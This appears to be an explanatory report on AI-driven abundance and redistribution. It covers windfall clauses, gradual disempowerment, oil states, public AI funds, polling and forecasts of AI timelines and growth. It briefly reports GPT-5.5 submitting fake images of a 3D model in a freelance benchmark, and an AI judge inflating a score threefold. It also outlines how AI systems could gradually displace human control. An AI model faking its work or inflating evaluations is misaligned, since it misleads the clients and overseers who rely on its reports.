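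| Annual profit as a share of world output | At $120 trillion of output | Share donated from this band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would donate about $251 billion, or $31 for each person in the world. A company might agree to this mainly because signing costs little while such profits look unlikely.

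The amount donated depends on how many companies share the market. One company with profits equal to 9 per cent of world output would donate about $1.9 trillion a year. Ten companies with profits of 0.9 per cent each would donate $96 billion between them, a twentieth as much from the same total profit. A company could also stay in a lower band by splitting itself up, unless the contract prevented it.

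No major AI company has publicly adopted the clause. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It replaced the cap with ordinary shares in October 2025, when profits above the cap had started to look more plausible. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the company.

### How much countries share now

The record of foreign aid suggests that countries will share very little. In 1970 the United Nations set a target for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income. In 2024 they gave about 0.33 per cent, or $212 billion, and the United States and several European countries have cut their aid since. Even the European Union, whose members have a common market and parliament, has a budget of only about 1 per cent of its members' national income, and much of that goes back to the countries that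 paid it.

Tax agreements have done better, probably because each government keeps the money it collects. The minimum tax is meant to stop countries undercutting one another and doesn't require them to send money abroad. The exemption that the United States obtained for its own companies shows how far such agreements depend on it. Poorer countries may get more influence through talks on a United Nations tax convention. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports that some members support an obligation to bring existing tax treaties into line with the convention.

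Korinek and Stiglitz think rich countries also have a selfish reason to share, because poor countries that only lose from globalisation may turn against it. That reason would weaken if rich countries no longer needed other countries' workers or factories.

Very poor people could gain a lot even if rich countries became no more generous. If those countries' output grew tenfold and they still gave 0.33 per cent of it in aid, aid would come to about $2.1 trillion a year. Divided among the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, that would be about $2,600 each a year, more than twice what they live on now. This could end extreme poverty if donors stopped cutting the share they give and the money reached the people who needed it, though it wouldn't close the gap between countries.

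## Whether people without economic leverage would keep being paid

People who live on foreign aid have almost no way to make donors continue it. If machines did nearly all the work, most people in rich countries could end up in a similar position, living on payments from governments and companies that no longer needed them.

### How people got their bargaining power

The argument that such payments might not last has four steps:

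1. Governments and companies need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. That need gives people bargaining power, because they can strike, leave, rebel or refuse an order.
3. Machines that can do all this work remove the need.
4. Payments then depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) use the title phrase to mean that powerful organisations lose their reason to invest in ordinary people when AI can do their work. For example, suppose a government spends £100,000 on a child's education and collects an extra £200,000 in tax over that child's career. The spending pays for itself even if nobody in the government cares about children. If AI does the work instead, the tax comes from the AI's owner, and the government gets nothing back for its £100,000. Drago and Laine accept that parents may still prefer human teachers,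 but they see no financial reason for the state to pay for them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about democracy, that states came to listen to their citizens partly because they relied on them for labour, taxes and military service. South Korea and Taiwan educated their people under autocratic governments, and both became democracies about two generations later. Weapons have also affected who holds power. Drago and Laine cite research on the Bronze Age, when metal was so scarce that only a small charioteer elite could have good weapons. Iron later armed much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Cheap military drones could reverse that if a few people controlled most of them.

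Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated force would have no people who could refuse, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it grew.

Citizens would still have the vote, but Kulveit and colleagues think governments may stay responsive more because they depend on their citizens than because of elections. If so, elections could continue but have little effect on what governments do once that dependence ends.

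Cash payments could even make people weaker. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state gains leverage over people when it distributes most of their income. A worker today can protest against the government and still collect wages. If everyone lived on a government payment, officials could suspend it for anyone identified in footage of a protest.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose power without anyone planning it. Companies and governments hand more decisions to AI because their rivals do, and even the owners of the machines may eventually lose control. In a mild version, people stay well off but have little influence. In a worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

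Competition between countries adds to the pressure not to pay people, because money spent on consumption can't also be spent on building more machines. Drago and Laine therefore expect a country with a generous basic income to risk falling behind its rivals.

The argument depends on nearly complete automation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while some essential jobs still needed people, those workers could strike. Drago and Laine also accept that culture and institutions can counteract incentives for a long time.

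### What happened in oil states

Some governments already get much of their income without taxing their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states because that income comes from rent on a resource, usually oil. These countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, and often less accountable governments, a pattern known as the "resource curse".

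Drago and Laine cite, as one of their examples, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has over $24 trillion of untapped minerals and where 73.5 per cent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. It isn't a very good test, because minerals still in the ground bring in no income, and the World Bank blames the country's condition on a long history of conflict and authoritarian rule.

Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who ruled them for the next forty years or so came to power.

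| Child deaths per 1,000 live births | 1971 | 2010 | Regional average, 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oman | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 | 89 |

Oman's sultan spent heavily on public services, while the president of Equatorial Guinea and a small circle kept most of their country's resource income. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share such income when they fear losing power, and Oman's sultan came to the throne during an armed rebellion. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of rebellion would protect people from a ruler with AI, because automated surveillance and drones could make a rebellion hopeless. A ruler who shares income out of fear can also stop paying once the threat has passed.

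Omanis got clinics and schools without gaining the power to remove the sultan. So a government can keep paying people who have very little say in how it runs the country, although their income then depends on its plans.

Norwegians got both the oil money and a political say. By the time their country found oil, it had long been a stable democracy, dating from 1905, with little corruption and a critical press. According to Drago and Laine, a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of oil states with other countries, because many oil states were autocracies before they found oil. It is also fairly good news for established democracies, including the United States.

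But Norway gets only about 30 per cent of its government revenue from oil, so it still needs taxpayers for the rest. A government that got 90 per cent of its revenue from AI companies would be in a position Norway has never been in. Oil can also run out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them, while owners of AI would have much less reason to do so.

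Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from companies rather than people. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. The share is worth following, but it is a poor warning sign on its own because it can be similar in very different countries. The Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, only slightly more than Norway gets from oil.

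### Pensioners, disabled people and everyone else

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already pays large sums to people whose labour it doesn't value highly, especially the old but also the disabled and the very poor. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would stop these payments from continuing indefinitely. A rich person who cheats on tax today faces courts and inspectors funded by other taxpayers, who keep paying partly because they would face the same punishment.

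Rich countries spend about 8 per cent of their output on public pensions, more than twenty times what they give in foreign aid. Their economies don't depend on the labour of pensioners or aid recipients, so the need for workers can't explain most of that gap. Pensioners can vote, many of them paid into the system, and almost every worker expects to become a pensioner. Poor people abroad have none of these advantages and must rely mostly on goodwill.

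It is less clear what would happen if nearly everyone became a recipient. Suppose that in a country of 100 people, each person who earns no wages and owns no machines receives £40,000 a year.

| | Today | After automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who pay | 70 workers | 5 owners of machines |
| People who receive | 30 | 95 |
| Income of those who pay | £7 million | £70 million |
| Cost of the payments | £1.2 million | £3.8 million |
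| Tax rate needed | 17% | 5% |

The payments become easier to afford, and the recipients now have 95 per cent of the votes. Ending the payments would raise the owners' after-tax income by less than 6 per cent, so the owners might not think it worthwhile to try to end them.

However, the owners would never expect to need the payment themselves. The threat of punishment would also be weaker, because three of the five could stop paying together and the other two would struggle to force them to resume. If the owners also controlled the machines that policed the country, the other 95 people's votes would count only as long as the owners respected them. Today's pensions show that people can still be paid after they stop being useful as workers, but those pensions exist in a society where most adults still work, pay tax and could serve in the army.

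### From donations to off switches

If goodwill isn't enough, people need some control over the machines or over those who run them. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give people over capital, and the table follows their order. Each arrangement guards against a different failure.

| Arrangement | What people control | What it guards against | New danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
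| Philanthropy | Nothing | A state that can't or won't tax owners | Donors can stop giving |
| Universal basic income | Votes for the politicians who tax companies | Owners who refuse to give | The state can stop paying, and companies can leave |
| Public fund | Votes for a government that is also a shareholder | Companies that move abroad to avoid tax | The state controls both payments and companies |
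| Personal capital | Their own shares and dividends | A government that keeps the money | Owners may sell, or be too scattered to act together |
| Personal capital with off switches | The machines themselves | Companies or courts that ignore owners' rights | Sabotage, blackmail and accidents |

Philanthropy could last if each robot owner refused to do business with any other owner who stopped giving. But a quarrel or a new bargain among the owners could end the arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

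A public fund that owns shares in a company still receives dividends if the company moves to another country, whereas a government relying on local taxes may lose that revenue. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan for donated shares with Bernie Sanders's compulsory transfer. If shares are donated, the size of the fund depends on how much the companies choose to give. A compulsory transfer could give the state too much power, since the same government could control the police, everyone's income and half the votes in the AI industry.

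If people own capital personally, dividends go directly to them rather than through the state. But a share is a legal claim that has value only while courts enforce it. A government that could ignore elections could probably cancel shares too.

Each citizen would own particular machines or buildings and have an off switch, a device that could redirect them, shut them down or even destroy them. People could then stop production without going to court, as workers do when they strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly. They include it mainly to show how far physical control could go.

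One danger of giving each owner an off switch is that essential services could fail often. Suppose a power grid needs 100 machines, each with a different owner, and fails if any one stops. If each owner has a 1 per cent chance of switching off on a given day, the grid works on only about 37 per cent of days (0.99^100). Requiring half the owners to agree to a shutdown would prevent most of these failures, but the switches were meant to avoid relying on someone to count votes and obey the result.

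The power to strike would also fade as companies built more robots, unless citizens could switch off the new ones too. If citizens could switch off all 1,000 robots in a country, but none of those built later, and the total doubled every year, they would control only an eighth of the robots after three years.

Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might hand out capital, such as shares or machines, even though giving people cash to buy it themselves would leave them more freedom. People may save too little, because they are used to living on wages and trusting the government. Spreading ownership may also protect everyone, including those who own nothing, from a few people with armies of drones. And a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers.

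### What Americans tell pollsters

All of this would be easier to set up while most people still have jobs and votes that count, so current public opinion matters. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked American adults about Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Support was 69 per cent among the 849 people who saw the question without his name and 64 per cent among the 841 who saw it with his name.

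The five-point difference could be chance in samples of this size. The gap was wider among Republicans, 59 per cent of whom supported the bill without the name and 48 per cent with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Neither question offered a "don't know" option or mentioned the government's seats on company boards or the loss to existing shareholders, so support might fall in a real campaign.

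A different question produced a lower figure. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,000 adults could select every AI policy they wanted from a list. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone a dividend was the most popular choice, at 39.9 per cent.

CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) gives a better idea of how support holds up. CSAIP, which also helps to develop such policies, tested 79 of them with the polling firm Blue Rose Research. People read short arguments for and against a policy before choosing a side, and 61 of the 79 still had more supporters than opponents. Help with jobs and training did significantly better than taxes, income support or public ownership. Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling group, found a similar preference among voters, with 74 per cent supporting a tax on AI companies to fund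 job training and 59 per cent supporting one to fund a universal basic income.

People seem to want work even when they imagine an economy that doesn't need it. Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans about a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that the most popular answer to who should own the machines was every citizen in equal shares. Even more respondents wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. But they preferred a job guaranteed by the government to a basic income, and most thought jobs give people dignity and purpose.

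A guaranteed job might well provide some of that purpose, but it wouldn't restore people's bargaining power. A strike by workers the economy doesn't need would do the government very little harm, and the government could abolish the jobs as easily as it could stop a cash payment.

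## How far away abundance is

AI may be able to do most work years before companies give it that work, and building enough machines to make goods plentiful may take longer still. Forecasts often merge these dates. For example, AI might be able to do all of an architect's work in 2028, building firms might not trust it with the job until 2033, and there might not be enough robots to build everyone a good house until 2045. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, similarly separates when an AI system gains an ability from when it affects the physical world.

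### When AI could do most work

The shortest forecasts rely on evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, using internal performance data, computing records, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI.

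The doubling is far from certain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which most jobs don't have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result.

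The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply five days after METR published. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They use the term to mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

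In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that the group's dates had hardly changed. Kokotajlo expected the superhuman researcher soonest, and even he gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. His version of the group's model gave a less than 4 per cent chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now infer from METR's figures. The group isn't sure why the model was so far off. Because the forecast moved this much after one report, it could move back just as quickly.

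The dates are so sensitive because acceleration can compound. Suppose research now runs at twice its old speed, and the speed doubles every six months. The first year would bring three years of ordinary progress (half a year at double speed and half a year at four times the old speed), and the second year would bring twelve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation of this kind implies superintelligence within a year. But the speed could level off, since AI researchers still need chips to test their ideas.

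Other forecasters also now expect advanced AI sooner. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that Sentinel, a forecasting group, now expects superhuman AI in about 2028 instead of 2031. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that professional forecasters and the public had been much too cautious, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. That is a good reason to take the short forecasts of AI progress seriously, but it doesn't show that the same people can predict how soon houses will be cheap.

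Elon Musk said in November 2025 that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years, so between 2035 and 2045. This would come later than a very capable model and require much more, because people could stop working only if machines were producing most of what they need.

### How much paid work AI can finish

The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that an AI agent completes well enough for a paying client to accept. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human reviewers compare each result with a professional's version, which typically took 11.5 hours to produce, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

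The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects in October 2025 and 16.1 per cent in July 2026. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Better models explain only part of the rise up to July, because the July agents also had a second AI that played a demanding client and sent poor work back.

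A company that used such an agent would save less than 41.3 per cent of its labour. Suppose it gives the agent 100 projects that would each take a person 11.5 hours. Someone spends an hour checking each result, and people redo the failures from scratch.

| Projects the AI gets right | Human hours needed | Compared with 1,150 hours without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 1,221 | 6% more |
| 16.1% | 1,065 | 7% less |
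| 41.3% | 775 | 33% less |
| 90% | 215 | 81% less |

On these assumptions, the best agent of October 2025 would have wasted the company's time, because an agent saves time only if it gets more than about 9 per cent of projects right. AI could therefore improve for years with little effect on a company's output and then start to save a lot of work quite suddenly. Checking may also take more than an hour. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a reviewer could detect the fakes only by opening the model. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, the judge overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold.

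Epoch AI has tried to automate its own office work, including graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best models in October met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two strongest, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI is only one small research group, but the result shows why a high test score doesn't mean a model can do a job. A chart with the right numbers and the wrong labels may meet most of the criteria, but someone still has to fix it before publication.

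### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones takes seriously the idea that machines could perform every task a human can, but in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) he expects growth to speed up slowly, because production depends on its "weak links", the essential tasks that improve least. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. The computer calculates almost instantly, but the user still has to decide what to calculate.

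Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put this into a formula. If all tasks are equally important, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (not between workers and machines) is 0.5, it simplifies to:

output = 1/(average of 1/Yᵢ)

Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done. If every Yᵢ starts at 1, output is 1. Now suppose a share s of the tasks becomes free and unlimited. For those tasks 1/Yᵢ falls to zero, so the average falls to 1 − s, and output rises to:

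1/(1 − s)

Free and unlimited AI that could do half of all tasks would only double output, while AI that could do 90 per cent of tasks would raise it tenfold. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output, so an infinite supply of software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer.

This limit assumes that people do no more of the remaining tasks than before. If displaced workers moved into those tasks and did them equally well, each task would get 1/(1 − s) times as much labour, and output would rise to 1/(1 − s)² times its original level.

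| Share of tasks that becomes free | Output if displaced workers don't move | Output if they all move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

An accountant can't become a nurse or an electrician in a month, so the middle column is the better guide to the first few years. Shortages of land and energy would stop growth long before output reached the largest figure. Even the smallest figure would be a big change if it came quickly. Doubling output over 20 years would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, which has averaged roughly 2 per cent in America for 150 years.

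To estimate the timing, Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American history since 1950 and then simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been fastest, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The historical data are rough, since they come from asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks industries had automated in each period, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

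Critics mostly accept the mechanism but dispute the dates. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) forecasts annual growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest case that Jones and Tonetti consider. An economy doubles in under three years at 30 per cent and in just under six at 13 per cent. The blog also forecasts earlier automation than their model allows. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links.

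The formula shows why forecasts can differ so much. Going from 90 to 99 per cent of tasks automated multiplies output by ten, as much as automating the first 90 per cent did. Two people can therefore agree about what AI does today and still forecast very different economies, if one expects AI to do the last tasks by 2030 and the other thinks that will take decades. If AI soon beats experts at all office work, most of the remaining weak links will be physical tasks, and they will last until robots can do them at a reasonable price.

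### The case for slow adoption

Organisations might take a long time to start using AI for jobs it can already do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came about four decades after the first power stations, when owners had redesigned their factories around many small motors and changed how people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that organisations will have to redesign their work in a similar way for AI, and that safety rules will slow adoption further in fields such as medicine.

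The economist Daron Acemoglu gave a low estimate of AI's effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that AI could affect about a fifth of tasks and that companies would find it worthwhile to automate just under a quarter of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. If costs on those tasks fell by about 14 per cent, then:

gain in productivity = 4.6% × 14.4% = about 0.66% over ten years

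That is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got 0.7 points a year, as Jones and Tonetti report.

Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) classifies about 80 per cent of job tasks, by working time, as exposed to language models or robots. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 26 per cent of American adults who use AI at work say that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Acemoglu's conclusion, which covers the ten years to about 2034, may still hold for a while because companies can be slow to use what AI can do.

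Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has held up better, because it doesn't need AI itself to improve slowly. National figures fit their view so far, but some companies have changed much faster than factories did when they adopted electricity. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson as it adopted agents.

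It also ran into a weak link, which was the time employees have to read what their agents produce. Reading all of it would take even non-technical employees half the working week, or the whole week if the agents doubled their output. Employees are building tools to monitor the agents instead, which may work, but a hospital or a bank would be slower to accept that nobody reads the results. Anthropic is also an unusual employer, since its staff build the technology and know how to use it.

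### What productivity figures can settle

American output per hour grew by an ordinary 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range for the past two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That suggests AI isn't yet doing a large share of the country's work, but it is consistent with abundance being either near or far off.

Two countries might both use AI for 4 per cent of tasks, but for different reasons. In the first, AI could already do 60 per cent, but companies haven't reorganised to use it. In the second, AI can do only 4 per cent. By the weak-links formula, output in both is about 4 per cent higher than it would be without AI. If AI took four years to reach that point, it added about 1 percentage point a year to growth in each country, which is easy to miss among the ordinary ups and downs in growth. When companies finish adopting AI,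 output in the first country will be two and a half times what it would be without AI, while output in the second will still be about 4 per cent higher.

Tracking productivity and adoption together can show whether the gains from AI are delayed or held back by a lasting bottleneck. If companies hand over far more work to AI and output per hour still grows at about 2 per cent a year, there is probably a lasting bottleneck. If productivity growth rises to 4 or 5 per cent as adoption spreads, the low figures of 2026 reflected only a delay. One more year of ordinary growth wouldn't settle the question, because the companies that will gain most may still be reorganising.

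### Forecasts for 2030

A wide range of outcomes lies between near-stagnation and explosive growth. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* presents results from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a 2026 report by Korinek and colleagues on the American economy in 2030. In their model, each job is a bundle of tasks. AI can take over some of a nurse's tasks, help with others, leave some unchanged and create new ones.

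If growth is between its normal rate and about twice that, unemployment stays within its historical range, and wages stay flat or rise depending on the industry. Office and professional workers suffer only in scenarios where growth is faster than ever before, and in those the country is far richer and so has more to share with them.

People's expectations for 2030 vary just as widely. Sacher and colleagues found that over half of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their present work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. The groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about what that would mean for jobs. Anthropic's staff have seen more of the technology, but they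 also do the kind of work it changes first.

Economists who accept the weak-links argument lean towards the lower end of the range. According to Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, Jones's work implies that AI will have only a modest effect on growth for a decade or two, even if its abilities keep improving very fast.

### Jobs could go before goods become cheap

Robots are a long way behind office software. Anthropic estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of physical tasks, though mostly in limited settings. But they are cheaper than people for only 0.3 per cent of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent.

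Past prices may be a poor guide to future ones, because AI could improve robot design and mass production could cut costs. If a robot's price had to fall to a tenth of its current level to compete, that would take 45 years at 5 per cent a year, but only about ten years at 20 per cent. Even so, a million robots whose number doubled every year would take about 12 years to match the size of the world's workforce.

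The best-known dates are therefore less contradictory than they look, because they apply to different events.

| Source | Event | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Musk | Work becomes optional | 2035 to 2045 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Growth explodes | Around 2060 |
| Anthropic, past price trends | Robots are cheaper for 10% of job tasks | About 2066 |

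If the first two rows and the last are roughly right, office workers could lose their jobs decades before robots make housing and food cheap. The gap would be much shorter if superhuman AI quickly solved the remaining problems in robotics. The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues are also evidence against a long gap, since knowledge workers suffer in them only when total output is growing at record speed. But total output can rise a lot through software, chips and data centres while the number of homes barely changes.

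Suppose a country has 100 workers who each earn £50,000, and an output of £8 million. AI takes over 20 office jobs at almost no cost. Output rises by only 10 per cent, to £8.8 million, because farms, building sites and care homes still need as many people. The 20 workers lose £1 million in wages between them, and the owners of the AI gain £1.8 million.

Replacing half of the lost pay would cost £500,000 a year, or 5.7 per cent of output. If output had grown fivefold first, the same payment would take only 1.25 per cent. The country can afford the payment even in the early years, since it is 28 per cent of what the owners have gained, but the extra output is only £8,000 per worker, which is too little to give everyone a high income. If the 20 people found other jobs, output would rise further and fewer of them would need help, though the extra competition might hold down pay in those jobs.

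AI may reduce pay before it reduces employment. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 American occupations and found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 per cent lower in those where people use AI most, but found no detectable effect on employment. The lowest-paid workers lost most, and there was no significant effect on the highest-paid. Edlich and Slok estimate the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Other changes since 2023 may also have affected these occupations, so AI may not explain the whole difference. If AI explains most of it, unemployment benefit would not reach the people affected, because they still have jobs.

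The order of events also affects which proposals could help in time. A tax on profits or capital income can start to raise money as soon as income shifts from wages to profits. A public fund that begins with a few per cent of AI companies' shares would pay very little to someone who loses a job in 2028, even if it paid a great deal in 2050. If abundance follows job losses within two or three years, longer unemployment benefits could cover most of the gap. If it takes 20 years, half a working life, people would need an income that didn't depend on finding another job.
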